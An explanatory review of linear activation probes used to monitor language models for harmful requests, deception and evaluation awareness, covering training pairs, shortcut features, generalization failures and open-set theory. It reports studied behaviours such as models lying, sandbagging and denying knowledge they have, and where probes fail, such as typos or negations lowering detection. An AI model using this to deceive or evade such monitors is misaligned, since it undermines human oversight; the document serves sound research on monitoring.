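# Do Safety Probes Trained on Narrow Contrasts Generalize to Unseen Situations?

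## Safety probes and what counts as an unseen situation

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally and returns a score for one property of the conversation, such as whether the user's request is harmful, whether the model's answer is deceptive, or whether the model represents the conversation as a test. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a neural network carries at each stage of its computation, and some probes now run in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google uses them in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

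Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, usually from a narrow source. The training data for a deception probe may contain only recited facts, half of them following an instruction to be honest and half an instruction to be dishonest. Its developers then want it to work on a sales negotiation, a coding task, or a conversation in which the model misleads someone without being told to. Whether it will work depends a good deal on how the new situation differs from the training examples.

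### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The layer updates that vector by adding the output of an attention mechanism, which uses this token and the tokens before it, and the output of a feed-forward network. These vectors are the model's activations, also called hidden states. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that is common in the probing literature, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a message of 100 tokens produces 8,000 vectors. Because attention mixes in earlier tokens, the vector at the end of a message can carry information about the whole message.

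To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model on labelled texts and stores the activations. The model itself stays frozen. Each stored vector x has a label y, which is 1 for a positive (a harmful request, say) and 0 for a negative. The researcher then fits a direction w, a vector of the same length as x, and a single number b, the offset. The score of a new activation is

score = w·x + b

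where w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The score rises as x moves along w, and the offset decides where zero falls.

There are two standard ways of finding w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over the training examples. This sum grows quickly when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong class. The other method needs no search. It takes the average activation of the positives, μ⁺, and the average activation of the negatives, μ⁻, and subtracts:

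w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A common offset, b = −w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2, makes the score zero midway between the two averages. Suppose activations had only two entries, with positives averaging (3, 1) and negatives averaging (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5, so the positive average scores 2.5 and the negative average scores −2.5.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that when a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges on the one with the widest margin. If an unrelated feature also varies in the data, and its direction overlaps with that of the property, maximizing the margin tilts w away from the property. The difference of means avoids this tilt if the unrelated feature varies independently of the label. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),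 where Σ is the covariance of the data around their class averages. This correction tilts w deliberately, and they recommend it when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is not guaranteed for a deployed safety probe.

Even the choice of layer can depend on the training set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier truth and deception probes, normally using the earliest layer with the best result on held-out training data. For two of the probes, this rule gave layers 4 and 5, which are very early in the model. The researchers instead chose the layers for these two probes by performance on a separate role-play dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36.

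The developer also has to pool the scores of a text's many tokens into one number that can trigger an alarm. The simplest rules take the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or the last token's score. Attention pooling learns a second vector that sets how much weight each token gets. The choice matters most when the passage that should trigger the alarm is short. Suppose ten tokens score 5 and every other token scores −1. The mean is 2 in a message of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a document of 1,000 tokens, while the maximum is 5 in both. However, taking the maximum can cause false alarms on long harmless documents, because they offer many chances for one stray high score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules on conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The rules that drew on every token did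 best, and the last-token rule did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it.

The last step compares the pooled score with a threshold. If the score exceeds it, the system raises an alarm, which may block the answer, stop it midway or send the conversation to a check that uses more compute.

### Why developers use probes

The main attraction of probes is that they need little computation. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe itself is extra. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B needs 8,192 multiplications per token, against roughly 70 billion for the model. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every conversation, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than such monitors. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes matched prompted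 Gemini classifiers with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model lowered the error below that of either method alone. Probes are also fast enough to abort a response while the model is generating it, a feature supported by the software for live models that *Undercurrent* (2026) describes.

A probe also doesn't depend on the model's text output being honest. A model that deceives its user may deny it when asked, and a monitor that has only the text must then detect the lie from its wording. For evaluation awareness, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe a further difficulty in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, which is that asking a model whether it is being tested strongly hints that it is. A probe can score an ordinary prompt without adding that question. These advantages assume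 that the activations encode the property in a form a small classifier can detect, and that the classifier learns that property from the training examples rather than something that merely accompanies it.

### Three targets and their training pairs

Training data is easiest to collect for harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) takes its positives from a published collection of malicious questions and its negatives from Alpaca, a dataset of short, harmless instructions. For deception, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reuses a widely used method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the same factual sentence follows either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. Nguyen and colleagues trained their main evaluation-awareness probe on 203 questions about being tested, each with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers.

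| Target | Example of a positive | Example of a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | "How to make a bomb" | "Generate a poem with 10 lines." |
| Deception | A scientific fact, after an instruction to be dishonest | The same fact, after an instruction to be honest |
| Awareness of being tested | "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with the answer yes | The same question, with the answer no |

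The right-hand column lists in-distribution negatives, which are harmless examples either from the same narrow source as the positives or from one fixed benign dataset. They vary considerably between targets. Alpaca covers many topics, but its instructions differ from malicious questions in phrasing and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. The honest half of the deception pairs matches the dishonest half almost word for word, which removes many accidental differences, but it contains no other kind of conversation. The evaluation-awareness set contains no real user requests on either side. Its probe's direction comes only from activations at the answer, yet Nguyen and colleagues average the probe's scores over all tokens of ordinary prompts.

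Other designs use pairs closer to the intended use. Each of the 16 pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) frames the same task once as an evaluation and once as deployment, so the negatives are at least tasks. Training sets vary even more in size than in design. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes, including one trained on 129,776 responses and another trained on a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers yes and no.

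### How researchers score a probe

In an example test set of nine texts, the four positives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the alarm flags three of the four positives, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives (75%) and on negatives (80%), here 77.5%. Plain accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. If one request in a hundred is harmful, an alarm that never goes off is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

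AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. The nine texts form 20 pairs of a positive and a negative, and the positive scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Below 0.5 the ranking is inverted, so at 0.1 a random negative outscores a random positive nine times in ten. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so moving the threshold changes only the other three figures.

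Many papers also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when a service handles many requests. At 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

### Four kinds of novelty

The mildest change keeps the behaviour and alters its format or topic. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a probe for malicious prompts after adding an average of 3.3 ordinary typos to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a question mark turned into a full stop, without changing the user's intent. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, and most of the effect is gone ten tokens later, so a probe that uses only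 the end of the user's message is vulnerable to typos near the end. Averaging over the last 16 tokens cut the loss to under one percentage point. Placing a harmful passage inside a very long document is also a change of this kind, and Kramár and colleagues found it harder for existing probe designs to handle.

Testing a probe on a new kind of the same behaviour is a larger step. Most examples involve deception, because the word covers so many things. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) separates instructed deception from deception that arises when a scenario only offers an incentive, and divides each into fabrication and omission. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) has separate training prompts for exaggeration, pretending to know something and forgery. In some cases, it is unclear what the probe's correct output would be. Von Klinski and colleagues had models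 play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted a false answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as its default assistant. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and warn that a model playing a role may sincerely take on the character's belief. A probe that does not flag the flat-earther's false answer is therefore wrong under the first definition but may be correct under the second.

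A harmless input can also be unlike any negative example in training. The formula w·x + b returns a score for every possible vector, including those far from all the training data. In the two-entry example above, the activation (10, 0) scores 17.5, seven times as much as the average positive, even if no training example resembled it. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", and found false positive rates of 40 to 80%. Nguyen and colleagues report the same problem with their probe for awareness of testing, which gave test-like scores to real users' requests that resembled benchmark maths problems. Such inputs are hard to avoid in deployment, where most traffic is harmless and no fixed dataset covers its variety.

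Finally, the model itself may change. Further training alters the activations, so a direction fitted to the old model may no longer line up with the property in the new one. The direct test is to apply the old probe, unchanged, to the new model. Another test is to retrain the probe on the new model to see whether the property is still detectable there at all. Cooney and colleagues used the second test on models they had trained to hold a hidden belief (for example, that the user is a woman), act on it when translating into French, and deny it when asked. Because they refitted their probes for each model, an outdated direction cannot explain the drop in probe performance they found. They also instructed the original models to behave the same way, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of an unfamiliar type of lie.

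How well safety probes generalize therefore depends on which of these changes they face. The main risk with a new format or a new type of lie is that the probe misses positives, while unfamiliar harmless text produces false alarms. Test sets seldom separate these changes. David and colleagues held out each of their 29 datasets in turn, a test that can introduce new topics, new forms of attack and new harmless text together. They added no typos to the text, and average AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across five probe designs. Results varied widely, mainly depending on which dataset they held out.

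## How the training pairs decide which direction a probe learns

Probe-fitting methods receive only activations and labels. Nothing in the data identifies harm, deception or awareness of testing as the property to look for, so any difference between the positives and the negatives can affect the direction w. A shortcut feature is a property that separates the training classes but isn't the property of interest. Phrasing and length are common examples.

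### A probe for harm that mostly detects questions

Suppose activations have only two entries, one for how harmful a request is and one for how strongly it is phrased as a question. The harmful training prompts are questions ("How do I make a bomb?") and average (1, 3). The benign ones are commands ("Write a poem") and average (0, 0). The difference of means is w = (1, 3). The harmful average scores 1·1 + 3·3 = 10 and the benign average scores 0, so the midpoint threshold is 5.

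| Input | Activation | w·x | Result at a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful training prompt | (1, 3) | 10 | Correct alarm |
| Average benign training prompt | (0, 0) | 0 | Correctly no alarm |
| Harmful command | (1, 0) | 1 | Missed |
| Harmless question | (0, 3) | 9 | False alarm |

Question form accounts for nine of the ten points between the two class averages. A held-out test set from the same source would not reveal the fault, because its harmful prompts would also be questions. Moving the threshold doesn't help with the new inputs, because the harmless question scores higher than the harmful command. The AUROC on a test set of inputs like these two would be 0.

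The covariance-corrected difference of means can fix the errors in the example if question form varies a lot within each class. Suppose question form has a variance of 1 and harm a variance of 0.04, with no correlation between them. The corrected direction is then (1/0.04, 3/1) = (25, 3), with a midpoint of 17. The harmful command scores 25 and the harmless question 9, so the probe classifies both correctly. If the variances are equal, the correction leaves the direction at (1, 3). Scripted training data probably resembles this second case more often, because a template repeats its wording while the property of interest varies from prompt to prompt.

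Changing the data is a more direct fix. If the benign prompts were also questions and averaged (0, 3), the difference of means would be (1, 0), and a threshold of 0.5 would classify all four inputs correctly. But developers can only balance the data against shortcuts they have noticed, and probes for harmful requests do use phrasing.

The usual deception pairs put the same sentence after different instructions, and attention carries the difference between the instructions into the sentence's activations. A probe may therefore learn to detect that the model was told to lie, and how well it transfers depends on which pair of instructions the developer picked. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post about deception probes, raises the same objection to how researchers evaluate them. If a model deceives only when prompted to, a probe can score well by detecting traces of the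 prompting.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

A shortcut can make a truth probe rank false statements above true ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, a direction fitted to the affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The direction probably tracked whether the subject and predicate belong together, which matches truth only in affirmative statements. In "The Sun is not a star", they belong together but the statement is false. A direction built from both affirmative and negated statements had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated ones.

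*Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained probes on simple statements about cities and countries in the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before any instruction training. On negated statements, these probes had the wrong sign, scoring false statements as more true than true ones. Their direction encoded whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the negation. Probes trained on the negated statements decoded their truth perfectly, so the base models did encode it. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way as the original ones had the correct sign. The same training pairs can therefore produce a probe for a different property in a different version of the model.

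Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes fail on negations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their critique as a reason to prioritize transfer over accuracy on data like the training set.

Even punctuation can change what the pairs contrast. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and used the activation at that token, which is the same in both members of a pair. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that differed, and the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 at the input embeddings. The correct value there is 0.5, since no computation has taken place.

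### Many directions fit the same examples

In the two-feature example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (4, −1) all give the average harmful prompt a higher score than the average benign one. With midpoint thresholds, (0, 1) wrongly flags the harmless question and misses the harmful command, while the other two classify both correctly. The training averages give no reason to prefer any of the three.

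With real activations, many more directions fit the training data. Requiring the probe's direction w to give each of n training examples a particular score sets up n linear equations in d unknowns, where d is the number of entries in the activation vector. If d is larger than n and the vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists for any choice of scores, even if the labels are random. With 500 examples and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the solutions fill a space of 7,692 dimensions. Perfect training accuracy is then always achievable, so reaching it doesn't show which direction the probe learned. Held-out examples from the same source narrow the choice to directions that work on that source, but these can include directions that rely on shortcuts.

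*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this freedom as a general problem in machine learning. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one reason a deception probe that is nearly perfect on its own dataset can do worse than chance on another.

The fitting method settles what the data leaves open, and it does so without reference to the property of interest. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that with fewer examples than dimensions the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so the corrected difference of means needs an extra term:

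w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. A very large λ gives the difference of means. As λ approaches zero, w approaches a direction along which the training examples within each class do not vary. All the positive training examples then get the same score, and all the negative ones share a different score. This looks ideal on the training data, but new examples may vary along that direction. Logistic regression has a similar setting, a penalty on large weights, and approaches its widest-margin boundary only as that penalty approaches zero.

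Sadeghi and Becker also used their directions for steering, adding each one to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the direction that detected the concept best differed from the one that steered best. Accurate detection is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the direction that drives the behaviour.

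*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of fitting a probe to the same labels. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions about format or style, one from the developer and one from the user, and trained probes to predict which one the model would follow. Peak balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.97 for the covariance-corrected version and 0.92 for logistic regression. The average cosines between the three directions were only 0.02 to 0.30, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 parallel. A classifier without access to activations reached 0.80 using only which instructions conflicted and how the prompt presented them. By that standard, the difference of means added almost nothing to what the prompt design already predicted.

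Low cosines do exaggerate the disagreement between probes. Activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, and a probe's weights along the others hardly change its scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that fewer than 100 dimensions matter in their data, out of 8,192. They therefore compare two probes A and B with a cosine weighted by Σ, here the covariance of the test data:

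(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Suppose probe A is trained on one dataset and probe B on another. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on B's dataset. It predicted almost perfectly how well A would do on that dataset (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). Al Zami and colleagues found a weaker relation for their own directions (0.67 against 0.41). They add that if B is nearly perfect, the weighted cosine comes close to measuring how well A separates the classes, which makes the prediction less surprising. Computing it also requires labelled examples of the new behaviour, so developers cannot use it to anticipate a kind of deception that nobody has collected yet.

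Ying and colleagues argue that the same model contains both general and narrow truth directions. A probe trained on all their types of truth and lying did well on every type, but many probes trained on only one type did not. After removing the shared directions from the activations, they still found other directions that classified one type accurately and the rest at close to chance. So if a probe fails on a new kind of falsehood, the model may still have a general direction that the probe did not learn from its narrow training data.

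### Removing one deception direction after another

One way to gauge how many directions can do the job is to find one, delete it and try again. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, did this for deception with a method called iterative nullspace projection. After training a linear classifier with direction w, they removed the component of every activation along w:

x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w

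They then trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated the procedure until accuracy fell to chance.

Their data came from six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all either Qwen 2.5 models or reasoning models fine-tuned from that family. Each model wrote persuasive arguments for one of two answers to a multiple-choice question, and an argument for the wrong answer counted as deceptive. Before any removal, the probes were less than 70% accurate on the smallest models, about 80% on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and above 90% on the larger reasoning model. The number of usable directions ranged from about 20 in Qwen 3B to nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

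These counts have more than one possible explanation. A model may represent deception redundantly. Arguments for wrong answers also differ from arguments for right ones in plausibility, in the facts they mention and perhaps in confidence, and each difference could supply its own directions. A probe could also succeed by detecting whether the defended option is correct, because the model received the same request in both cases with only the option changed. Boxo and colleagues concede that soliciting incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. Under any of these explanations, a probe trained on such data is unlikely to find a unique deception direction, since dozens of others would have worked.

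Klindt (2026) argues in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, in vision models, a linear probe can recover a property even from a random network if it has enough features. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of how the trained network organises that property.

### Choosing the components that transfer

If a narrow training set contains both useful and misleading directions, a probe might transfer better once the misleading ones are out of reach. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their one source of training data was Roleplaying, a set of simple scenarios that give the model an opportunity to lie. They had three target datasets:

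- In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit in a report that it used inside information.
- Insider Trading Confirm comes after the model has hidden that fact, and asks it to confirm that it used no such information.
- Sandbagging instructs the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks and behave normally on others.

GPT-4o labelled the responses, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 172 deceptive and 59 honest training examples. For each of these 231 responses, they averaged the layer 15 activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to the vectors. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

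To find out whether the model lacked the information or the probe had missed it, Yoo and Skapars computed the first 100 principal components of the source activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. They then trained new probes on each target using only these components. On held-out examples, the new probes scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on Sandbagging. The information was therefore available in the directions along which the source data varies, but the source-trained probe had learned a direction that didn't carry over to the targets.

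The researchers used a greedy search to show that a probe could learn a better direction from the source data. The search starts with no components. At each step, it trains a probe on the source examples with each unused component added in turn, then keeps the component that most improves AUROC on the target. It stops when no component adds more than 0.001. The researchers ran the search on four fifths of a target dataset and scored the probe on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. On average, the search chose 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging.

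These probes learn all their weights from the source data, but a greedy search chooses their components using target labels, which a developer preparing for an unfamiliar kind of deception does not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore treat the greedy result as an upper bound on what selecting components could achieve. The bound is practical rather than mathematical, since a search that adds one component at a time can miss better combinations.

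Simple rules failed to find the same components. Keeping the components with the most variance matched the greedy search only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the original probe already did well. Ranking components by their weight in the source-trained probe gave about the same transfer as using all the activations. Yoo and Skapars also ranked them by their weight in a target-trained probe, which requires target labels. This worked on Insider Trading Report but fell below chance on Sandbagging. A possible reason is that a component can separate the classes in both datasets but with opposite signs, so weights learned on the source point the wrong way on the target.

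The last method used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as a judge and no target data. For each of the 100 components, the model received the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component was rated above 6. A probe restricted to the 19 components rated 6 in two separate runs scored 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search. On Sandbagging, it scored 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap. Insider Trading Confirm left too little room for improvement to tell the methods apart.

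One component that received a 6 is described as contrasting denying or deflecting with giving details. Another is described as contrasting words about medical leave with words about project status. It received a 3, yet the greedy search picked it for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. Either the description misses something, or the search partly relies on chance features of the target datasets. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any component from the running model to check the role the judge assigned to it, and their results come from one layer of one model and one source dataset.

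### Directions from role-play

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) restricted the probe before using any deception dataset. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and an organiser of cover-ups, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact checker. Every character answered the same ten questions about what to disclose, for example in a project handover that would make the speaker look bad. They then averaged each character's activations over all its answers to get one vector per character. Because the characters answered the same questions, comparing their vectors largely cancels out the questions' topics.

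To use these character vectors as a detector, a researcher can subtract the average of the honest characters from the average of the deceptive ones, which gives a direction that needs no further training. Alternatively, the researcher can project each activation onto the first three principal components of the character vectors and train an ordinary probe on the resulting three coordinates. This probe has only three weights to fit, so a quirk of its training dataset can affect it only if the quirk shows up in those coordinates.

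Mahadik and Skapars used ten evaluation datasets, five of deception and five of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with a separate set of characters for sycophancy. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the three-coordinate probes beat probes on the full activations for most pairs. The gains were largest where the full probe had transferred badly. However, some three-coordinate probes did worse than the full probes on the dataset they were trained on. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters into one set of coordinates helped many probes transfer from one behaviour to the other.

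The method replaces one contrast with another, and the new contrast has its own shortcuts. A spin doctor and a whistleblower differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in honesty. The researchers also explored several families of characters and report that adding more does not steadily improve the results. They tested only two models, the larger with 8 billion parameters.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

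Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the persona method for Llama 3.3 70B and evaluated it on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open-weight models produced. For Llama, they used five of its datasets and a set of instruction pairs, training each probe on one of the six and testing it on the other five. Probes on the full activations averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others. The three-coordinate persona probe averaged 0.639 on the others, so the advantage it had in small models did not carry over. The simpler difference between deceptive and honest characters did better, at 0.832.

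Much of the trouble came from one dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it does know. The published deceptive characters lie by controlling what they disclose, and none pretends to be ignorant. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added four characters who deny knowledge they have, three who sincerely don't know, and three who know the answer and give it. The direction learned with these additions averaged 0.916.

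Several controls make this gain less impressive:

- The researchers also built directions from randomly chosen characters. Adding more random characters to these sometimes improved them by as much, so the gain may not depend on the particular roles.
- With the knowledge dataset left out, a probe trained on all the other datasets together was level with the extended direction (0.915 against 0.917).
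- Also with that dataset left out, the contrast between sycophantic and blunt characters transferred best of all, at 0.936, although none of its characters is deceptive.

Of the 139 lies in the knowledge dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers are not, so a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916. To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues selected the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, the three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, but the middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions reached as high as 0.733. At the benchmark's alarm threshold, the direction built from the new characters alone flagged 88% of all lies in the dataset and 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials rather than lies.

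Their alternative, the knowledge direction, uses scripted denials instead of lies written by the model. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that a model of this size can answer with certainty and 60 that nobody can answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers placed the same denial after each question, so the words of the reply could not separate the two groups. The direction is the difference between the average activations over the denials in each group. It scored 0.793 on the identical replies, above the random range.

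This result is consistent with a direction that tracks whether the model knows the answer, but it doesn't prove that the direction does so. The questions still differ, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. The lies and honest denials in the test also answer different questions. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs did about as well on the same replies, at 0.779.

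The researchers repeated the tests on three more models. The table's second column is the extended persona direction's average AUROC on other datasets minus the full-activation probe's. The remaining columns concern lies and honest denials with the same wording.

| Model | Persona direction minus full probe | Best persona direction, same wording | Knowledge direction, same wording | Top of random range |
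|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.184 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.106 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | +0.094 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.175 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma comparison has only 34 lies and fixes only the opening sentence of the reply, so its last three figures are very uncertain. The evidence for the failure on Qwen is stronger. Qwen often broke character, so the researchers built a second set of role-plays in which it stayed in character far more often, but the persona direction still did worse than the full probe.

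Adding the persona and knowledge directions gave an average of 0.922 on Llama, no clear improvement over the extended persona direction alone. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the persona direction caught 47% of lies, the sum caught 38%, and the instruction-pair probe caught 32%.

Al Zami and colleagues designed the new characters and the knowledge direction after seeing the persona method fail on the knowledge dataset, so fresh data provides a fairer test. On a separate set of Llama's lies, under system prompts they had not used before, the extended persona direction scored 0.977 and the instruction-pair probe 0.971, which is not a clear difference. They also fixed their method before applying it to eight datasets from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that includes models trained to lie. The sum of the two directions averaged 0.657, which would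 have placed it 16th of 30 entries. The persona direction alone averaged 0.705, and the instruction-pair probe 0.784.

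## What learning theory says about inputs unlike the training data

Better training pairs can improve a probe's direction, but any linear probe still puts every input on one side or the other of a boundary in activation space. Computer vision researchers encountered this problem years before safety probes existed, because an image classifier trained only on dogs, frogs and birds has to label a raccoon as one of the three. In the task they call open-set recognition, some test inputs belong to classes that never appeared in training, and the system should label them as unknown.

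### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task a formal definition. A classifier looks for one class of interest. Its training data contain known positives (dogs, say) and known negatives (frogs and birds). The test data also include unknown classes, all of which count as negatives. Far from all the training data, in what the researchers call open space, there is no good basis for calling an input positive. Open space risk measures how much of a classifier's positive region lies there:

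R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier calls x positive and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the positive training examples. A good open-set classifier minimises the sum of this risk and a weighted measure of its errors on the training data. Training accuracy affects only the second term.

A linear classifier calls everything on one side of a flat boundary positive, however far away it is. This region is a half-space. Suppose the training data fit inside a ball of radius r, the boundary passes through the ball's centre, and everything between this ball and a larger one of radius R counts as open space. In d dimensions, the risk is then

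R_O = 1 − (r/R)^d

In two dimensions with r = 2, the risk is 0.96 when R = 10 and 0.9996 when R = 100. More training data or a better w can move or rotate the boundary, but the positive region remains a half-space and the risk still approaches 1 as R grows.

For vectors of 8,192 numbers, the risk is within 10⁻³⁵ of 1 even if R is only 1% larger than r. This extreme figure shows a weakness of the measure, which weights all volume equally although real activations occupy very little of it. Scheirer and colleagues chose equal weighting because nobody knows how probable the unknown classes are, and they accept that other definitions are possible. A risk near 1 therefore means that the probe labels a vast region without evidence. The risk doesn't predict how many of the probe's alarms will be false, because that depends on where real inputs fall.

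### Confident scores far from the data

Suppose a probe's negative training examples cluster around (−1, 0) and its positive ones around (1, 0). Logistic regression gives w = (2, 0) and b = 0, so the score is twice the input's first entry, and the probe classifies all its training data correctly.

| Input | Distance to nearest cluster centre | Score | Reported probability of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
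| Average positive (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Average negative (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Unfamiliar input (4, 9) | 9.5 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Unfamiliar input (−4, 9) | 9.5 | −8 | 0.0003 |

The probe assigns a higher probability to (4, 9) than to the average positive, although nothing like (4, 9) appeared in training. The probability depends only on how far an input lies beyond the boundary. The second entry has no effect, so (4, 9) and (4, 0) get the same score.

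The input (−4, 9) matters just as much for safety. Open-set recognition treats unknown classes as negatives, so by its standards the probe handles this input correctly. But an unfamiliar input to a deception probe may be a new kind of lie, and the probe would classify it as not deceptive with near certainty. Treating unfamiliar inputs as harmless would reduce false alarms but miss more lies, so a safety system needs a third output, "unknown", that triggers a closer check.

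### Ways to bound the positive region

Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first and classifies an input as positive only if it falls between the two. The method starts from a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary has the widest margin. It places the second boundary at the highest-scoring positive training example, then shifts both boundaries to balance training errors against the distance between them.

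The classifier was trained on images from one collection, Caltech 256, and tested with negatives from another, ImageNet. In one set of experiments, the training negatives came from only five classes and the test negatives from 87. The classifier's F-measure, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of positives it finds, was significantly higher than that of ordinary linear support vector machines in all but one comparison. However, its F-measure fell as the number of negative classes in training decreased.

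In the example above, a slab that accepts scores from 0 to 4 rejects (4, 9), which scores 8. But because a slab is bounded in only one direction, it still accepts (1, 9), which scores 2 and is just as unlike the training data. A safety probe with an upper limit might also miss a request more blatantly harmful than any in training, because the request could score above the limit.

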